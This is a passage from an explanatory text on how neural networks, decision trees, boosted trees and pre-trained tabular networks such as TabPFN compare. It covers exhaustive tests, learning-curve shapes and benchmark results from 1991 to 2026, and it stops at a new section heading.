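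The matching score doesn't prove that the network missed the same 12 robots. An exhaustive test can show whether it did, because it produces a list of errors as well as a percentage. Thrun and colleagues printed diagrams of all 432 robots for most methods, with a box around each robot the model misclassified.

### What 432 correct answers establish

The test showed that Thrun's networks gave the right answer on MONK-1 and MONK-2 for all 432 robots that the six attributes can describe. His chapter also prints the networks' weights, on two pages at most, but the result doesn't depend on reading them. A perfect score on a random sample of 100 robots would have been much weaker evidence, because Langford's bound would still have allowed a true error rate of 3%, or about 13 of the 432.

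The result also holds for any mixture of robots. If a factory began to produce mostly square-headed robots with flags, the networks would still classify every one correctly. ID3's 67.9% accuracy applies only if all 432 robots are equally common.

Even if Thrun had trained fifty networks and kept the one with the best test score, that network would still be correct on all 432 inputs. But the repeated attempts would undermine the claim that backpropagation, given 169 examples and no access to the other answers, will usually find the rule. The published comparison uses one training set per problem, so it gives only one point on each method's learning curve, and that point is not an average over several training sets.

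The report contains plots labelled as learning curves in Walter Van de Welde's chapter on tree programs. They run to 500 examples, which he drew at random from the training set. That set has 124 robots for MONK-1, so the same robots repeat, and the later part of each curve shows the effect of repetition more than of new data.

### Thirty attributes

Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible inputs. Thirty such attributes give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 inputs, which a computer running the model a million times a second could test in about 18 minutes. Testing every input with fifty attributes would take about 36 years. Numerical attributes increase the number of inputs even faster. Ten measurements with 100 possible readings each give 10²⁰ inputs.

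As the number of possible inputs grows, getting the right answers becomes impractical before running the network on every input does. Thrun and colleagues had the right answers for all 432 inputs because they had written the rules. An expert labelling one input every second, day and night, would take 34 years to label the billion combinations of thirty attributes. For most of those combinations there may be no real case to consult, such as a patient with that exact record.

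Duch (2000) objected that researchers often test learning methods in artificial, noiseless domains such as the MONK's problems, and that these tests don't make clear how useful the methods are for real data with overlapping classes. Classes overlap when identical descriptions have different outcomes. For example, two patients with the same record may fare differently, so a complete list of answers would have to give a probability for each record, and estimating each probability would require data from many patients.

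Testing a network on every possible input requires knowing the right answer to each one, and the rule or table that supplies those answers could replace the network. A network may still be useful if the rule is slow to compute, as with chess endgames that a program can solve by long search. But people usually train a model on a small dataset because they don't know the answers for the remaining inputs.

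Thrun later proposed validity interval analysis, a way to extract if-then rules from neural networks by checking many inputs at once. The method assigns each input unit a range of values and calculates the range that each unit's output can then take. For a network trained on MONK-1, one could fix the jacket as red and leave the other five attributes open. If the lowest possible output is still above the threshold for "yes", the calculation shows that the network answers "yes" for all 108 red-jacketed robots, without running it on any of them. The ranges may be too wide to decide the question, and someone still has to know that "yes" is the right answer for every red jacket.

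## Learning curves on real datasets, from five in 1991 to 265 in 2025

The MONK's comparison used invented robots and gave each method one training set per problem. In the same year, Shavlik, Mooney and Towell tested ID3, a perceptron and a network with a hidden layer on five datasets and drew learning curves for all of them (*Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, 1991). Earlier researchers had used four of the datasets to test tree and rule learners, and the fifth to test a network.

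### Five datasets in 1991

The soybean data describe 289 diseased plants by 50 attributes, such as the weather and the state of the leaves, and the task is to identify which of 17 diseases each plant has. The chess positions come from endgames of king and rook against king and pawn. The audiology data cover patients with hearing disorders, and the heart data cover patients of the Cleveland Clinic. NETtalk is a collection of English words for teaching a program to read aloud. The program receives a letter with three neighbours on either side and must predict the middle letter's sound and stress. The main comparison used only the "A" sounds.

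Shavlik and his co-authors trained on two thirds of the examples in each class, tested on the rest, and repeated this for ten random divisions. All three programs received the same yes-or-no inputs, one for each value of each attribute, except that numerical heart measurements became numbers between 0 and 1. The network had a tenth as many hidden units as inputs and outputs combined. For the soybeans, it had about 22 hidden units and 5,000 weights, a hundred times as many weights as the restaurant network. Training stopped when the network got 99.5% of the training examples right or had gone through them 5,000 times.

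| Dataset | Examples | Classes | ID3 | Perceptron | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 289 | 17 | 89.0% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Chess endgame | 591 | 2 | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Audiology | 226 | 24 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 77.7% |
| Heart disease | 296 | 2 | 71.2% | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| NETtalk, "A" sounds | 444 | 18 | 63.1% | 57.2% | 66.4% |

The geometric mean of held-out accuracy over the five datasets was 78.5% for ID3, 73.8% for the perceptron and 82.2% for backpropagation. The corresponding training times were 98 seconds, 130 seconds and 15,100 seconds (more than four hours).

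Backpropagation's lead over ID3 was statistically significant only on soybeans and heart disease. The perceptron also beat ID3 on soybeans but lost to both other methods on the remaining four datasets, though it trailed ID3 by only 2 points on audiology. The significance test treats the ten divisions as independent, but any two training sets share about two thirds of their examples, so the stated confidence levels of 95% to 99.9% are too high. Backpropagation's heart-disease lead, about nine patients in a test set of 99, would probably remain significant under a stricter test. Its soybean lead, five plants out of 102, is less likely to.

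ID3's trees classified every heart patient in the training sets correctly but only 71.2% of patients outside them, a generalisation gap of 29 points. The network's gap was 15 points. Heart disease was the only dataset with numerical attributes, and Shavlik and colleagues suggest that networks handle these better. But in 1989, Weiss and Kapouleas had compared backpropagation with CART, another program for growing trees, on four datasets that all contained numerical attributes, and each method did better on two.

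A network's advantage can also come from the form of the rule being learned. In an earlier experiment by Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier, with 106 DNA sequences and no numerical attributes, backpropagation scored 92% and ID3 82%. The task was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where a gene's transcription begins. A promoter can bond with a protein at several sites, and enough of those bonds must form, no matter which. Like the majority function, this kind of rule is easy to express as a count but requires a large decision tree.

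The coding of the answers could also change which model scored higher. With 808 words of NETtalk and one output for each of 115 combinations of sound and stress, ID3 scored 64.8% and the network 63.0%. The researchers then replaced the 115 outputs with 26, most of which describe features of a sound, such as the position of the tongue. The network's score rose to 72%, while ID3's stayed at about 65%. With the 26 outputs, ID3 had scored only 49% before the researchers turned off its pruning and changed how they combined the answers of its 26 trees.

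The paper reports accuracies and times but does not print any trees or network weights. It notes that symbolic methods can produce readable rules and that large trees can also be very hard to read, but it does not examine ID3's trees for faults. Its scores also don't show whether the tree and the network got the same patients wrong.

### Leaves that rest on few examples

For the learning curves, Shavlik and colleagues trained on the first N examples of each training set and gradually increased N. Each point is an average over three training sets, except for NETtalk, which had only one. On soybeans and NETtalk, the network and the perceptron did better than ID3 when N was small. On heart disease, the network led at every size. On chess and audiology, the three curves stayed close together. So the network equalled or beat ID3 on small training sets on all five datasets, though an average of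 three runs can't establish small differences.

Their explanation relies on work by Holte, Acker and Porter, who had found that leaves covering few training examples have much higher error rates than leaves covering many. Researchers call the leaves with few examples small disjuncts, since each leaf is one alternative ("or") in the rule that the tree represents. The simplest condition that picks out a handful of examples is often too general, so it also matches new cases that belong to other classes.

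Suppose that three examples reach a leaf and all have the same label. If they were a fair test of the leaf, a rule that is wrong 63% of the time would still pass once in 20 attempts. With 30 examples that agree, a rule that passes once in 20 attempts is wrong 9.5% of the time. But the examples in a leaf aren't a fair test, because ID3 chose its splits to make them agree.

A small training set produces a tree with mostly small leaves, especially when there are many classes. The soybean training sets contained 11 plants for each disease. Chess has two classes, so its leaves can be larger. The audiology data have 24 classes, but about three quarters of the patients belong to five of them, which may be why ID3 kept up with the network there. A network has no separate leaves, and every training example affects weights that the network also uses for other inputs. This explanation fits the five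 curves, but its authors left testing it to future work.

Fisher and McKusick had found the opposite in 1989, with ID3 ahead on small training sets and backpropagation overtaking it as the number of examples grew. The results differ because of how each study trained its network. Fisher and McKusick updated the weights once for each new example, so after 50 examples the network had received only 50 updates. Shavlik and colleagues trained afresh at each size, until the network fitted the examples or reached the limit of 5,000 passes. Fisher and McKusick's curve therefore rises both because the network has more examples and because it has had more training, and a reader can't separate the two effects.

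In one of the 1991 curves, the perceptron's accuracy on the heart disease data declined slightly as the training set grew. The program stopped as soon as it detected that no set of weights could fit all the examples, and it kept the weights it had then. Its final accuracy on the training set was 63.1%, so it did poorly even on the patients used to train it. A program that kept searching for the best possible fit would not have this fault.

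### Curves that cross

In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) looked for places where the learning curves of the two methods cross on 36 two-class datasets. They built trees with two versions of C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, one of which averages ten trees. Logistic regression, which computes a single weighted sum, is equivalent to a neural network with one unit and no hidden layer.

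They averaged ten runs at each training-set size and gave both methods the same training and test sets. The largest training set had 12,800 examples in the median dataset and 1.2 million in the biggest, which contained patent records. They counted a win only if each method's mean lay more than one standard deviation from the other's.

The curves crossed on 15 datasets. On 11 of those, logistic regression was at least as good on small training sets and the trees were better on large ones. One method led at every size on only 14 datasets, the trees on nine and logistic regression on five. The trees overtook logistic regression at around 10,000 examples on census income data, while the curves for the patent data crossed after 100,000.

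Logistic regression has a fixed number of weights. Once the training set is large enough to estimate them well, more examples change almost nothing and the curve levels off. C4.5 can keep adding leaves, so its curve keeps rising, but with few examples it fits chance patterns. Which method does better depends on noise as well as training-set size. Perlich and colleagues measured how well the best model on each dataset could rank members of one class above those of the other. On datasets where this was easy, the trees had the higher accuracy at the largest training-set size in 18 of the 20 cases in the results table. On datasets where it was hard, logistic regression won six, drew two and lost two of the ten on which the methods differed.

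The choice of training-set size can therefore decide a comparison. At the size that suited the trees best on each dataset, they had 22 wins, 13 ties and one loss against logistic regression. At the sizes that suited logistic regression best, the same trees had 8 wins, 14 ties and 14 losses on the same datasets. The three researchers use this to explain an earlier comparison on 32 datasets, in which the average training set had 900 examples and logistic regression had a 7% lower error rate than C4.5.

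Crossings also affect an ordinary held-out test. Suppose a researcher holds out a third of a dataset, trains two methods on the rest, picks the one with the better score and retrains it on everything. The test compared the methods at two thirds of the final training size. If their curves cross between that size and the full size, the researcher has picked the method that does worse at the full size, even if the test set was so large that chance played no part.

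Each curve begins at about five times as many training examples as the logistic regression has weights, so these curves don't show what happens with a few dozen examples. They also don't show where the curve for a network with hidden units would cross the curve for a tree. Such a network can represent far more than a single weighted sum, so its curve may level off later.

### Testing the shape of thousands of curves

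*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves for 265 classification datasets from OpenML. It replaces LCDB 1.0 from 2022, which concluded that the large majority of curves are well-behaved, meaning mainly that error keeps falling as the training set grows and that each additional example helps less than the last.

Yan and his co-authors thought the old curves had too few points to show this. LCDB 1.0 increased the training set by about 41% at each step. The new version increases it by about 9%, in the sequence

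n_k = ⌈16 · 2^(k/8)⌉, for k = 0, 1, 2, ...

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This gives 16, 18, 20, 21, 23, 25, 27, 30 and 32 examples, and so on. For each dataset, they set aside a tenth of the examples as a test set in five different ways. They divided each remainder into training and validation examples in another five ways, which makes 25 repeats. Each repeat produces its own curve, measured on the validation examples, and the analysis uses the average and spread of the 25.

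The first test looks for error that rises with more data. The size of the violation is the largest increase in C(n), the average error rate, between any smaller training set and any larger one:

ε_mono = max(0, max over i < j of [C(n_j) − C(n_i)])

If the error is 20% with 100 examples, 24% with 200 and 15% with 400, the violation is the 4-point rise between 100 and 200 examples. LCDB 1.0 compared only neighbouring training-set sizes, so it could miss a slow rise in error over several steps.

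The second test checks for diminishing returns. It compares the error at a middle training-set size with a straight line drawn between the errors at a smaller and a larger size. If the middle error lies above the line, the curve is not convex. For example, with errors of 40%, 38% and 10% at 100, 200 and 300 examples, the line passes through 25% at 200, and the curve lies 13 points above it because the error fell by only 2 points between 100 and 200 examples, then by 28 between 200 and 300.

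Chance produces some bumps in almost any curve, so the researchers kept only those that passed a significance test. For the largest violation in each curve, they compared the errors repeat by repeat with a paired t-test, correcting for the number of comparisons. A curve with 44 training-set sizes, from 16 to 664 examples, contains 946 pairs of sizes, so they would divide the usual 5% threshold by 946, which lowers it to about 0.00005. For convexity, which involves three sizes at a time, they would divide by 13,244. They counted every curve without a significant violation as well-behaved. The correction is strict, but the t-test has the same weakness as in 1991, because the 25 repeats draw on one dataset and overlap heavily.

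On unscaled data, 14.4% of the curves failed at least one of the two tests, compared with 8.1% in LCDB 1.0 by the same method. These percentages depend on which learning programs the database includes, because some programs' curves fail far more often than others'. The next table gives some of the results over all 265 datasets, before and after standardising (subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation).

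| Learning program | Ill-behaved, raw inputs | Ill-behaved, standardised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Boosted trees | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Perceptron | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Network with a hidden layer | 27.9% | 16.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid version | 58.1% | 42.6% |

The decision tree had an ill-behaved curve on four datasets, and the network had one on 74. If the t-test often flagged noise as a violation, the tree should have had ill-behaved curves on more datasets, so most of the network's violations are probably real.

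Scaling affects a network because each unit adds up its weighted inputs. If one column holds incomes in the tens of thousands and another holds ages, the incomes dominate every sum until training adjusts the weights. A tree compares one column at a time with a threshold, so a change of units only moves the threshold. Linear discriminant analysis also uses a weighted sum, but it calculates the weights from the averages and spread of each class, so if a column's values double, its weight halves and the answers stay the same.

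Standardising helps networks more on some datasets than on others. It reduced the number of ill-behaved network curves from 21 to 5 on the 72 datasets that OpenML's curators had selected partly to exclude very easy problems, but only from 53 to 39 on the other 193.

The published version of *LCDB 1.1* adds newer programs, including TabPFN, a pre-trained network for tabular data, and raises the share of ill-behaved curves to about 15%. It covers 32 programs, according to the slides by Yan and colleagues.

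A model with a well-behaved learning curve can still perform poorly, and the average can hide a group of inputs on which more data made it worse. Suppose one example in 20 belongs to a rare group. If adding data raises the error from 10% to 30% in that group and lowers it from 12% to 9% elsewhere, the overall error still falls, from 11.9% to about 10%. The curve passes both tests even though the model is now three times as likely to be wrong about the rare group.

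### Peaks, dips and sudden improvements

Yan and colleagues distinguish three shapes among the ill-behaved curves. In peaking, the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the training set grows. This is also called sample-wise double descent; "double descent" alone usually refers to the same pattern as the model grows. In dipping, the error falls and then rises without recovering. In a phase transition, it drops abruptly after a long stretch of slow progress.

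Peaking is easiest to understand for a linear model that fits d weights to n examples. If n is far below d, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and the usual method chooses the set with the smallest weights. If n is far above d, no set of weights fits every example exactly, and the noise in individual examples averages out. When n is close to d, there may be only one exact fit, and reproducing the noise in every example can require very large weights, which make predictions for new inputs swing wildly. In the database, linear discriminant analysis peaks when the number of examples is about equal to the number of inputs. This happens on a quarter of the 265 datasets, but the true share is probably higher, because about 15% of the 72 selected datasets have fewer than 16 inputs, and a peak there would come before the first point on the curve.

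The network's peaks mostly come from the way the software, a Python library called scikit-learn, divides the training set into batches. It updates the weights after each batch, and the last batch contains whatever examples are left over. With batches of 200, a training set of 609 examples ends with a batch of nine. The network then makes a full update based on only those nine examples, which can spoil the fit. The peaks appear at the same training-set sizes on many datasets, which revealed the cause. Standardising the inputs removes them completely from the 72 selected datasets. Someone who compared a tree with a network trained on unscaled inputs at one of these sizes would conclude that the tree was better, when the network had only done worse because of its small last batch.

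Dipping can happen when a model's form doesn't suit the data. For example, a program might average the training examples of each class and assign a new input to the class with the nearer average. Suppose two classes are equally common, with class A split equally between clusters at −1 and +1 on a line and class B in one cluster around 0. With one example of each, the program might have an A at −1 and a B near 0. It then puts the boundary at about −0.5, classifies all of B and half of A correctly, and has an error rate of 25%. With thousands of examples, it estimates the averages more accurately, but both are close to 0, so the boundary runs through the middle of B and the program is wrong half the time.

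The database can show only that error was significantly higher at the last training-set size than at some earlier one, and some of those curves might recover with more examples. Dipping in this weaker sense occurs in 7.8% of the curves on unscaled data and in 4.2% of the neural network's curves.

Learning curves that worsen with more data are avoidable in principle. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025) cites proofs that some learning algorithms never get worse on average with more data and still approach the lowest possible error. One of these proofs uses an existing algorithm as a black box. The ordinary learning algorithms in LCDB 1.1 have no such guarantee.

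Yan and colleagues had no automatic test for phase transitions and picked out examples by eye. All the examples come from the neural network, and feature scaling removed the transitions. The delayed generalisation of small networks trained on arithmetic looks similar on a plot, but it develops over training steps on a fixed training set.

### Extending a curve, and choosing a model early

People fit formulas to learning curves to estimate how much data they need. A common choice is a power law:

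C(n) = a + b(n + d)^(−c)

The number a is the error that remains however many examples there are, c controls how quickly the rest disappears, and b and d adjust the height and the starting point. (This d is not the number of weights.) With a = 0.05, b = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 0, the formula gives an error of 15% at 100 examples, 10% at 400 and 6% at 10,000.

When b and c are positive, this formula can only fall, and it falls more slowly as n grows. It can't reproduce a peak or a dip with any choice of parameters. The typical squared error of the fit was more than ten times as large for curves with a significant rise in error as for curves without one, and curves that weren't convex showed the same pattern. Another formula, which is S-shaped, can follow a sudden improvement but not a rise in error.

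These results measure how well the formula fits the points it was fitted to. Predicting the error at larger training sizes is harder, because a formula fitted to the first half of a curve cannot show a later peak. Yan and colleagues also note that choosing a learning program by extrapolation often works no better than choosing the one with the lowest error so far.

Choosing the program that is ahead so far can also go wrong if the curves cross. Successive halving, a popular way to save computing time, chooses programs this way. It trains every candidate on a small training set, drops the worst, and repeats with a larger training set until one is left. The researchers tried it on two groups of five programs, one whose curves rarely cross and one whose curves often do. In the first group, it almost always ended with the best or second-best program. In the second group, when it started from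 16 examples, it missed both about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for picking a program at random. Starting from 59 examples narrowed the gap between the groups.

*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) later tested a different selection method on an easier task. It used curves from the 72 selected datasets but left out two programs because at least half of their curves were ill-behaved. It then kept only the 27 datasets that had complete curves up to the 44th training-set size for all 22 remaining programs.

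### Default settings

Everything in LCDB 1.1 ran with scikit-learn's default settings, so the database compares default networks with default trees. As Viering and Loog warned, the best settings can change with the number of examples, and the database can't show whether the network's 27.9% would hold after careful tuning. Yan and colleagues left tuning to future work because the untuned curves had already taken 600,000 hours of processor time. They defend the defaults as reasonable choices by the software's community, and many people do use them unchanged. The earlier comparisons had the same limitation. Perlich and colleagues ran C4.5 with its defaults, and Shavlik and colleagues gave all their networks the same learning rate so that hand-tuning wouldn't favour backpropagation.

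*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) deliberately keeps settings fixed across all training-set sizes on 18 datasets, to isolate the effect of adding data. Its curves therefore show how one configuration improves, which may differ from how well the method could do with settings tuned for each size. It also tests every point of a curve on the same fifth of the dataset, which is about 61 people for its table of 303 heart patients. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for that many people is 10 percentage points either way. Because all the points share most of this error, the shape of the curve is more reliable than its height.

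To predict who will have a child, *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) tunes a model trained on survey answers once at each training-set size and uses the chosen settings for all 30 random subsamples of that size. For a model trained on population registers, with up to three million examples, it keeps the default settings, which had also given the best model on the full data. Tuning once per size takes a thirtieth of the computation needed to tune on every subsample, but the spread of the 30 results then leaves out the variation that comes from tuning. Someone with a single small dataset has to choose the settings from that dataset too, and may choose badly.

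## Small tables today, boosted trees against pre-trained networks

The comparisons so far mostly used single trees, but for about twenty years, people who wanted the most accurate predictions from tabular data usually combined hundreds of them. Since 2025, a new kind of network has outperformed these combinations on the main public benchmarks for small tables. Its developers pre-train it on millions of synthetic tables, and it then makes predictions for a new table without changing its weights.

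### How trees came to lead

A boosted-tree program builds its model as a sum of small trees. Suppose the first tree values a house at £260,000 and the true price is £300,000. The program fits the second tree to errors like this one and adds only a fraction of its output, say a tenth. If the second tree predicted the £40,000 error exactly, the valuation would rise to £264,000. If every later tree also predicted the remaining error exactly, the error would fall below £5,000 after 20 corrections. For a yes-or-no question, the program turns the total into a probability. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs of this kind. A random forest instead grows each tree separately, from a random sample of the examples, and combines the trees' predictions by vote.

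Xu, Kinfu and colleagues (2021), in *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests*, drew learning curves for random forests of 500 trees and for networks with one to three hidden layers. They used 72 OpenML datasets, cut the larger ones to 10,000 examples, and trained on eight sizes, from about five examples per class to 80% of the dataset. Their measure was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

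Here p_o is the share of correct answers and p_c is the share expected by chance. If 90% of the right answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of zero.

In the learning curves that Xu and his co-authors published, forests tended to be more accurate at the larger training sizes, and results varied widely between datasets at every size. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that forests excel on small tabular datasets. Xu and his co-authors also tuned each model only once, on the whole dataset, and kept those settings for the smallest training sets. They left boosted trees for later work.

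Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux gave three reasons for the trees' lead in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022). One is that tables often contain columns unrelated to the answer. A tree tends to pass over a column with a low information gain, while a network starts with random weights on every column and has to learn to ignore the useless columns. Another is that the right answer may change abruptly, for example at an age limit. A tree can represent such a change with one threshold, but ordinary training favours smooth functions in a network.

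The third reason is that each column of a table usually means something by itself. If someone replaced a patient's height and weight with two mixtures of them, a network could undo the mixing in its first layer, while a tree would need many more splits. With the original columns, a tree benefits from testing one column at a time because this rules out many functions that are unlikely to be right.

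Duncan McElfresh and colleagues compared networks and boosted trees on 176 datasets in *When do neural nets outperform boosted trees on tabular data?* (2023). On many of them, the difference in performance was too small to matter.

### Training on invented tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, presented a network called TabPFN that learns how to predict from tables in general. An earlier version handled at most 1,000 rows. They trained the new one as follows:

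1. A program invents a table. It draws a random causal graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows from causes to effects. For each row, it feeds random noise into the top of the graph. Each arrow transforms what passes along it, for instance with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise. Some of the points become the table's columns and one becomes the label. The program then distorts some columns and deletes some entries, as real tables are rarely clean.
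2. The program hides the labels of some rows. The network receives the whole table, with the remaining labels, and gives a probability for each possible value of the hidden ones.
3. Backpropagation adjusts the weights so that the correct hidden labels get higher probabilities.
4. The program repeats this with new tables, 64 at a time, for about two million rounds. After that the weights stay fixed.

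The user gives the finished network the labelled rows of a real table together with the rows to predict. The network fills in the missing labels the way it did in training. For a classification problem, it does this four times by default, with the columns shuffled or rescaled differently each time, and averages the results.

TabPFN is a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates its description of each item by taking a weighted average of information from other items. It computes the weights from the items themselves. In TabPFN, the items are the table's cells, usually grouped in pairs. Each layer combines information across each row and then down each column. The rows to predict receive information from the labelled rows but not from one another, so the prediction for one patient doesn't depend on which other patients are in the same batch.

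The penalty in step 3 is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 90% and 2.30 for a probability of 10%. Minimising it over all the invented tables pushes the network towards the answer that Bayes' theorem would give if the new table came from the same generator:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D)

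The sum runs over every recipe φ that the generator might have used. Each recipe gives a prediction for the new row x, and that prediction gets more weight the better the recipe fits the labelled rows D. The network only approximates this sum, because nobody could compute it directly.

A simpler generator shows how the choice of invented tables affects the answer. Suppose that in half of its tables the label copies the first column, and in the other half the label is a coin toss. In a new table with three labelled rows, the label matches the first column every time. A coin would do that one time in eight, so the probability that the label copies the column is now 8/9. The probability that the label matches in a fourth row is 8/9 plus half of 1/9, or 94%. If the label copied the first column in only a tenth of the invented tables, the probability for the fourth row would be 74%.

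### TabPFN against four hours of tuning

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets (regression means predicting a number). They used every dataset from existing collections that had up to 10,000 rows, 500 columns and ten classes. They split each dataset ten times, with 90% of the rows for training, and spent up to four hours tuning the settings of each competing method.

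Their main measure for classification was ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They rescaled the results on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On this scale, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings and CatBoost 0.752. Tuning raised these averages to 0.952 and 0.822. For regression, TabPFN scored 0.968 and tuned CatBoost 0.875. With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and still scored higher than every tuned rival.

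Rescaling allows averaging over very different datasets, but it hides how large the differences between methods are. If the methods' AUCs on a dataset run from 0.85 to 0.90, TabPFN's lead of 0.13 after tuning amounts to less than 0.01 in AUC.

Another of their results is easier to interpret. TabPFN trained on half of the rows did as well as CatBoost, at its default settings, trained on all of them. For someone who has 300 patients and can't recruit more, that may matter more than a small gain in AUC.

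CatBoost still won on some datasets, and Hollmann and colleagues expected it or similar programs to do better on larger tables and very irregular regression problems. TabPFN also took a thousand times as long as CatBoost to predict one new row (0.2 seconds, with 10,000 training rows and ten columns).

### The standings in September 2026

Noah Hollmann and two partners founded Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the version released on 14 September 2026, which accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. This version has 220 million weights, compared with about 7 million in the 2025 classifier.

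Rival networks that work on the same principle include TabICL, Google's TabFM and LG's EXAONE-Tabular. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the second version of TabICL gained from more varied synthetic tables, changes to the network's design and a different training procedure.

These networks are usually compared with boosted trees on TabArena, a continually updated benchmark. *TabArena* (2025) introduced it with 51 datasets and 16 models, in about 25 million runs. *Position* (2026) lists 30 datasets with two classes, eight with more, and 13 regression problems. In the benchmark's 2025 results, networks did as well as boosted trees or better. These networks included TabM and RealMLP, which train from scratch on each table.

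TabArena ranks methods by Elo ratings, as chess federations rank players. If one method's rating is D points above another's, the chance that it does better on a given test is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

These are some of the ratings Prior Labs reports for the 36 smaller datasets, which have 500 to 10,000 training rows. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means winning 91% of the time. "Tuned" methods also combine several of the settings tried during tuning.

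| Method | Kind | Elo | Fitting time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Pre-trained network | 1824 | 1.5 s |
| TabFM+ | Pre-trained network | 1806 | 10.7 s |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pre-trained network | 1796 | 2.1 s |
| EXAONE-Tabular | Pre-trained network | 1708 | 1.9 s |
| TabPFN-3 | Pre-trained network | 1611 | 2.0 s |
| TabICLv2 | Pre-trained network | 1553 | 0.8 s |
| RealMLP, tuned | Network trained from scratch | 1455 | 3,772 s |
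| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1372 | 892 s |
| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1349 | 1,739 s |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1311 | 884 s |
| CatBoost, default | Boosted trees | 1305 | 8.5 s |
| RealMLP, default | Network trained from scratch | 1212 | 15.7 s |
| LightGBM, default | Boosted trees | 1158 | 3.6 s |

TabPFN-3.5 is 424 rating points ahead of tuned LightGBM, so it should win about 92% of the time. The margins of error are mostly between 30 and 130 points, which is too wide to settle the order of the top three but still leaves a clear gap between the best pre-trained networks and all the boosted trees. The three boosted-tree programs were best on almost none of the 36 datasets.

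Tuning matters a great deal among the lower-ranked models. CatBoost beats RealMLP when both use their default settings but loses to it when both are tuned. TabPFN-3.5's lead would have been 638 points instead of 424 if it had been compared with untuned LightGBM. Boosted trees still lose to the pre-trained networks, however, even after hundreds of times as much computing on the new table.

### The size of the lead

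Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin, so a method can lead by hundreds of points and still be only slightly more accurate. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) reports unscaled results for the 17 TabArena datasets with at most 2,500 examples. On the eight with two classes, tuned XGBoost has an average AUC of 0.839 and the 2025 TabPFN has 0.844. TabPFN leads clearly on some, such as hazelnut contamination (0.988 to 0.975), but trails on a credit dataset (0.761 to 0.788).

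Other estimates of the gain differ. *TabTune* (2025) reports a gain over boosted trees of 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy in one passage and 1.5 to 2.5 points for the two best networks in another. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) covers only four datasets. It reports that the gain over tuned trees is typically less than 1 point, and that TabICL does worse than XGBoost on census income data.

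On medical tables, the results depend on the dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores of 0.842 for TabPFN-3 and 0.828 for XGBoost on diabetes data, and 0.901 and 0.885 on heart disease data. Both leads are smaller than the spread of the individual results. On two intensive-care databases, MIMIC and eICU, XGBoost leads by about 0.03, well above the spread.

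These tests used older networks than TabPFN-3.5. For the newest networks, Prior Labs reports how much switching to the best method on each dataset would reduce each method's error. On the 36 smaller datasets, the average reduction is 9.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 18.1% for tuned LightGBM. These percentages can look large when little error remains. Over all 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 does slightly worse than TabFM+ on this measure, which Prior Labs attributes mainly to two datasets where the AUC is already above 0.997.

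### Who chose the tables and ran the tests

TabArena uses 51 datasets chosen from 1,053, and other researchers might have chosen different ones. None of the training sets has fewer than 500 rows, so the table above doesn't show which method is best with 50 patients. The benchmark also leaves out many difficult tables. BeyondArena, a 2026 benchmark, adds tables with very many rows or columns, text, or columns with many categories. Earlier pre-trained networks did worse than tuned conventional models on these tables and on data from new groups or later periods. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first overall on BeyondArena, though tuned networks trained from scratch still do better on the largest tables.

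The people who run the benchmark often also build the networks. Prior Labs lists five of the TabArena paper's seven authors as contributors to TabPFN-3.5. A sixth, David Holzmüller, helped develop both TabICLv2 and RealMLP. Grinsztajn, who explained in 2022 why trees were ahead, is now on the TabPFN team. In the MONK's comparison, too, advocates of each method ran it themselves. TabArena has better safeguards, because every method gets the same fixed splits, the code is public, and the benchmark stores each model's predictions for others to check.

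A pre-trained network might also have been trained on the test tables. Hollmann and colleagues argue that synthetic training data avoids this, and they chose TabPFN's settings using development datasets that did not overlap with the test datasets. But *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a network, Real-TabPFN, that continues its training on real tables, so its makers have to make sure that those tables include no benchmark table or close copy of one.

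Leakage can still happen gradually when a network is trained on synthetic data. If developers score version after version on the same 51 datasets, they are more likely to keep design choices that happen to suit those datasets. They can also adjust the synthetic tables, as Prior Labs did for TabPFN-3.5 by making them more like the wide tables, long category lists and grouped data on which earlier networks had done badly in BeyondArena. This may well make the network better at such problems in general, but measuring the improvement requires datasets that played no part in its development.

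### Few rows, many tables

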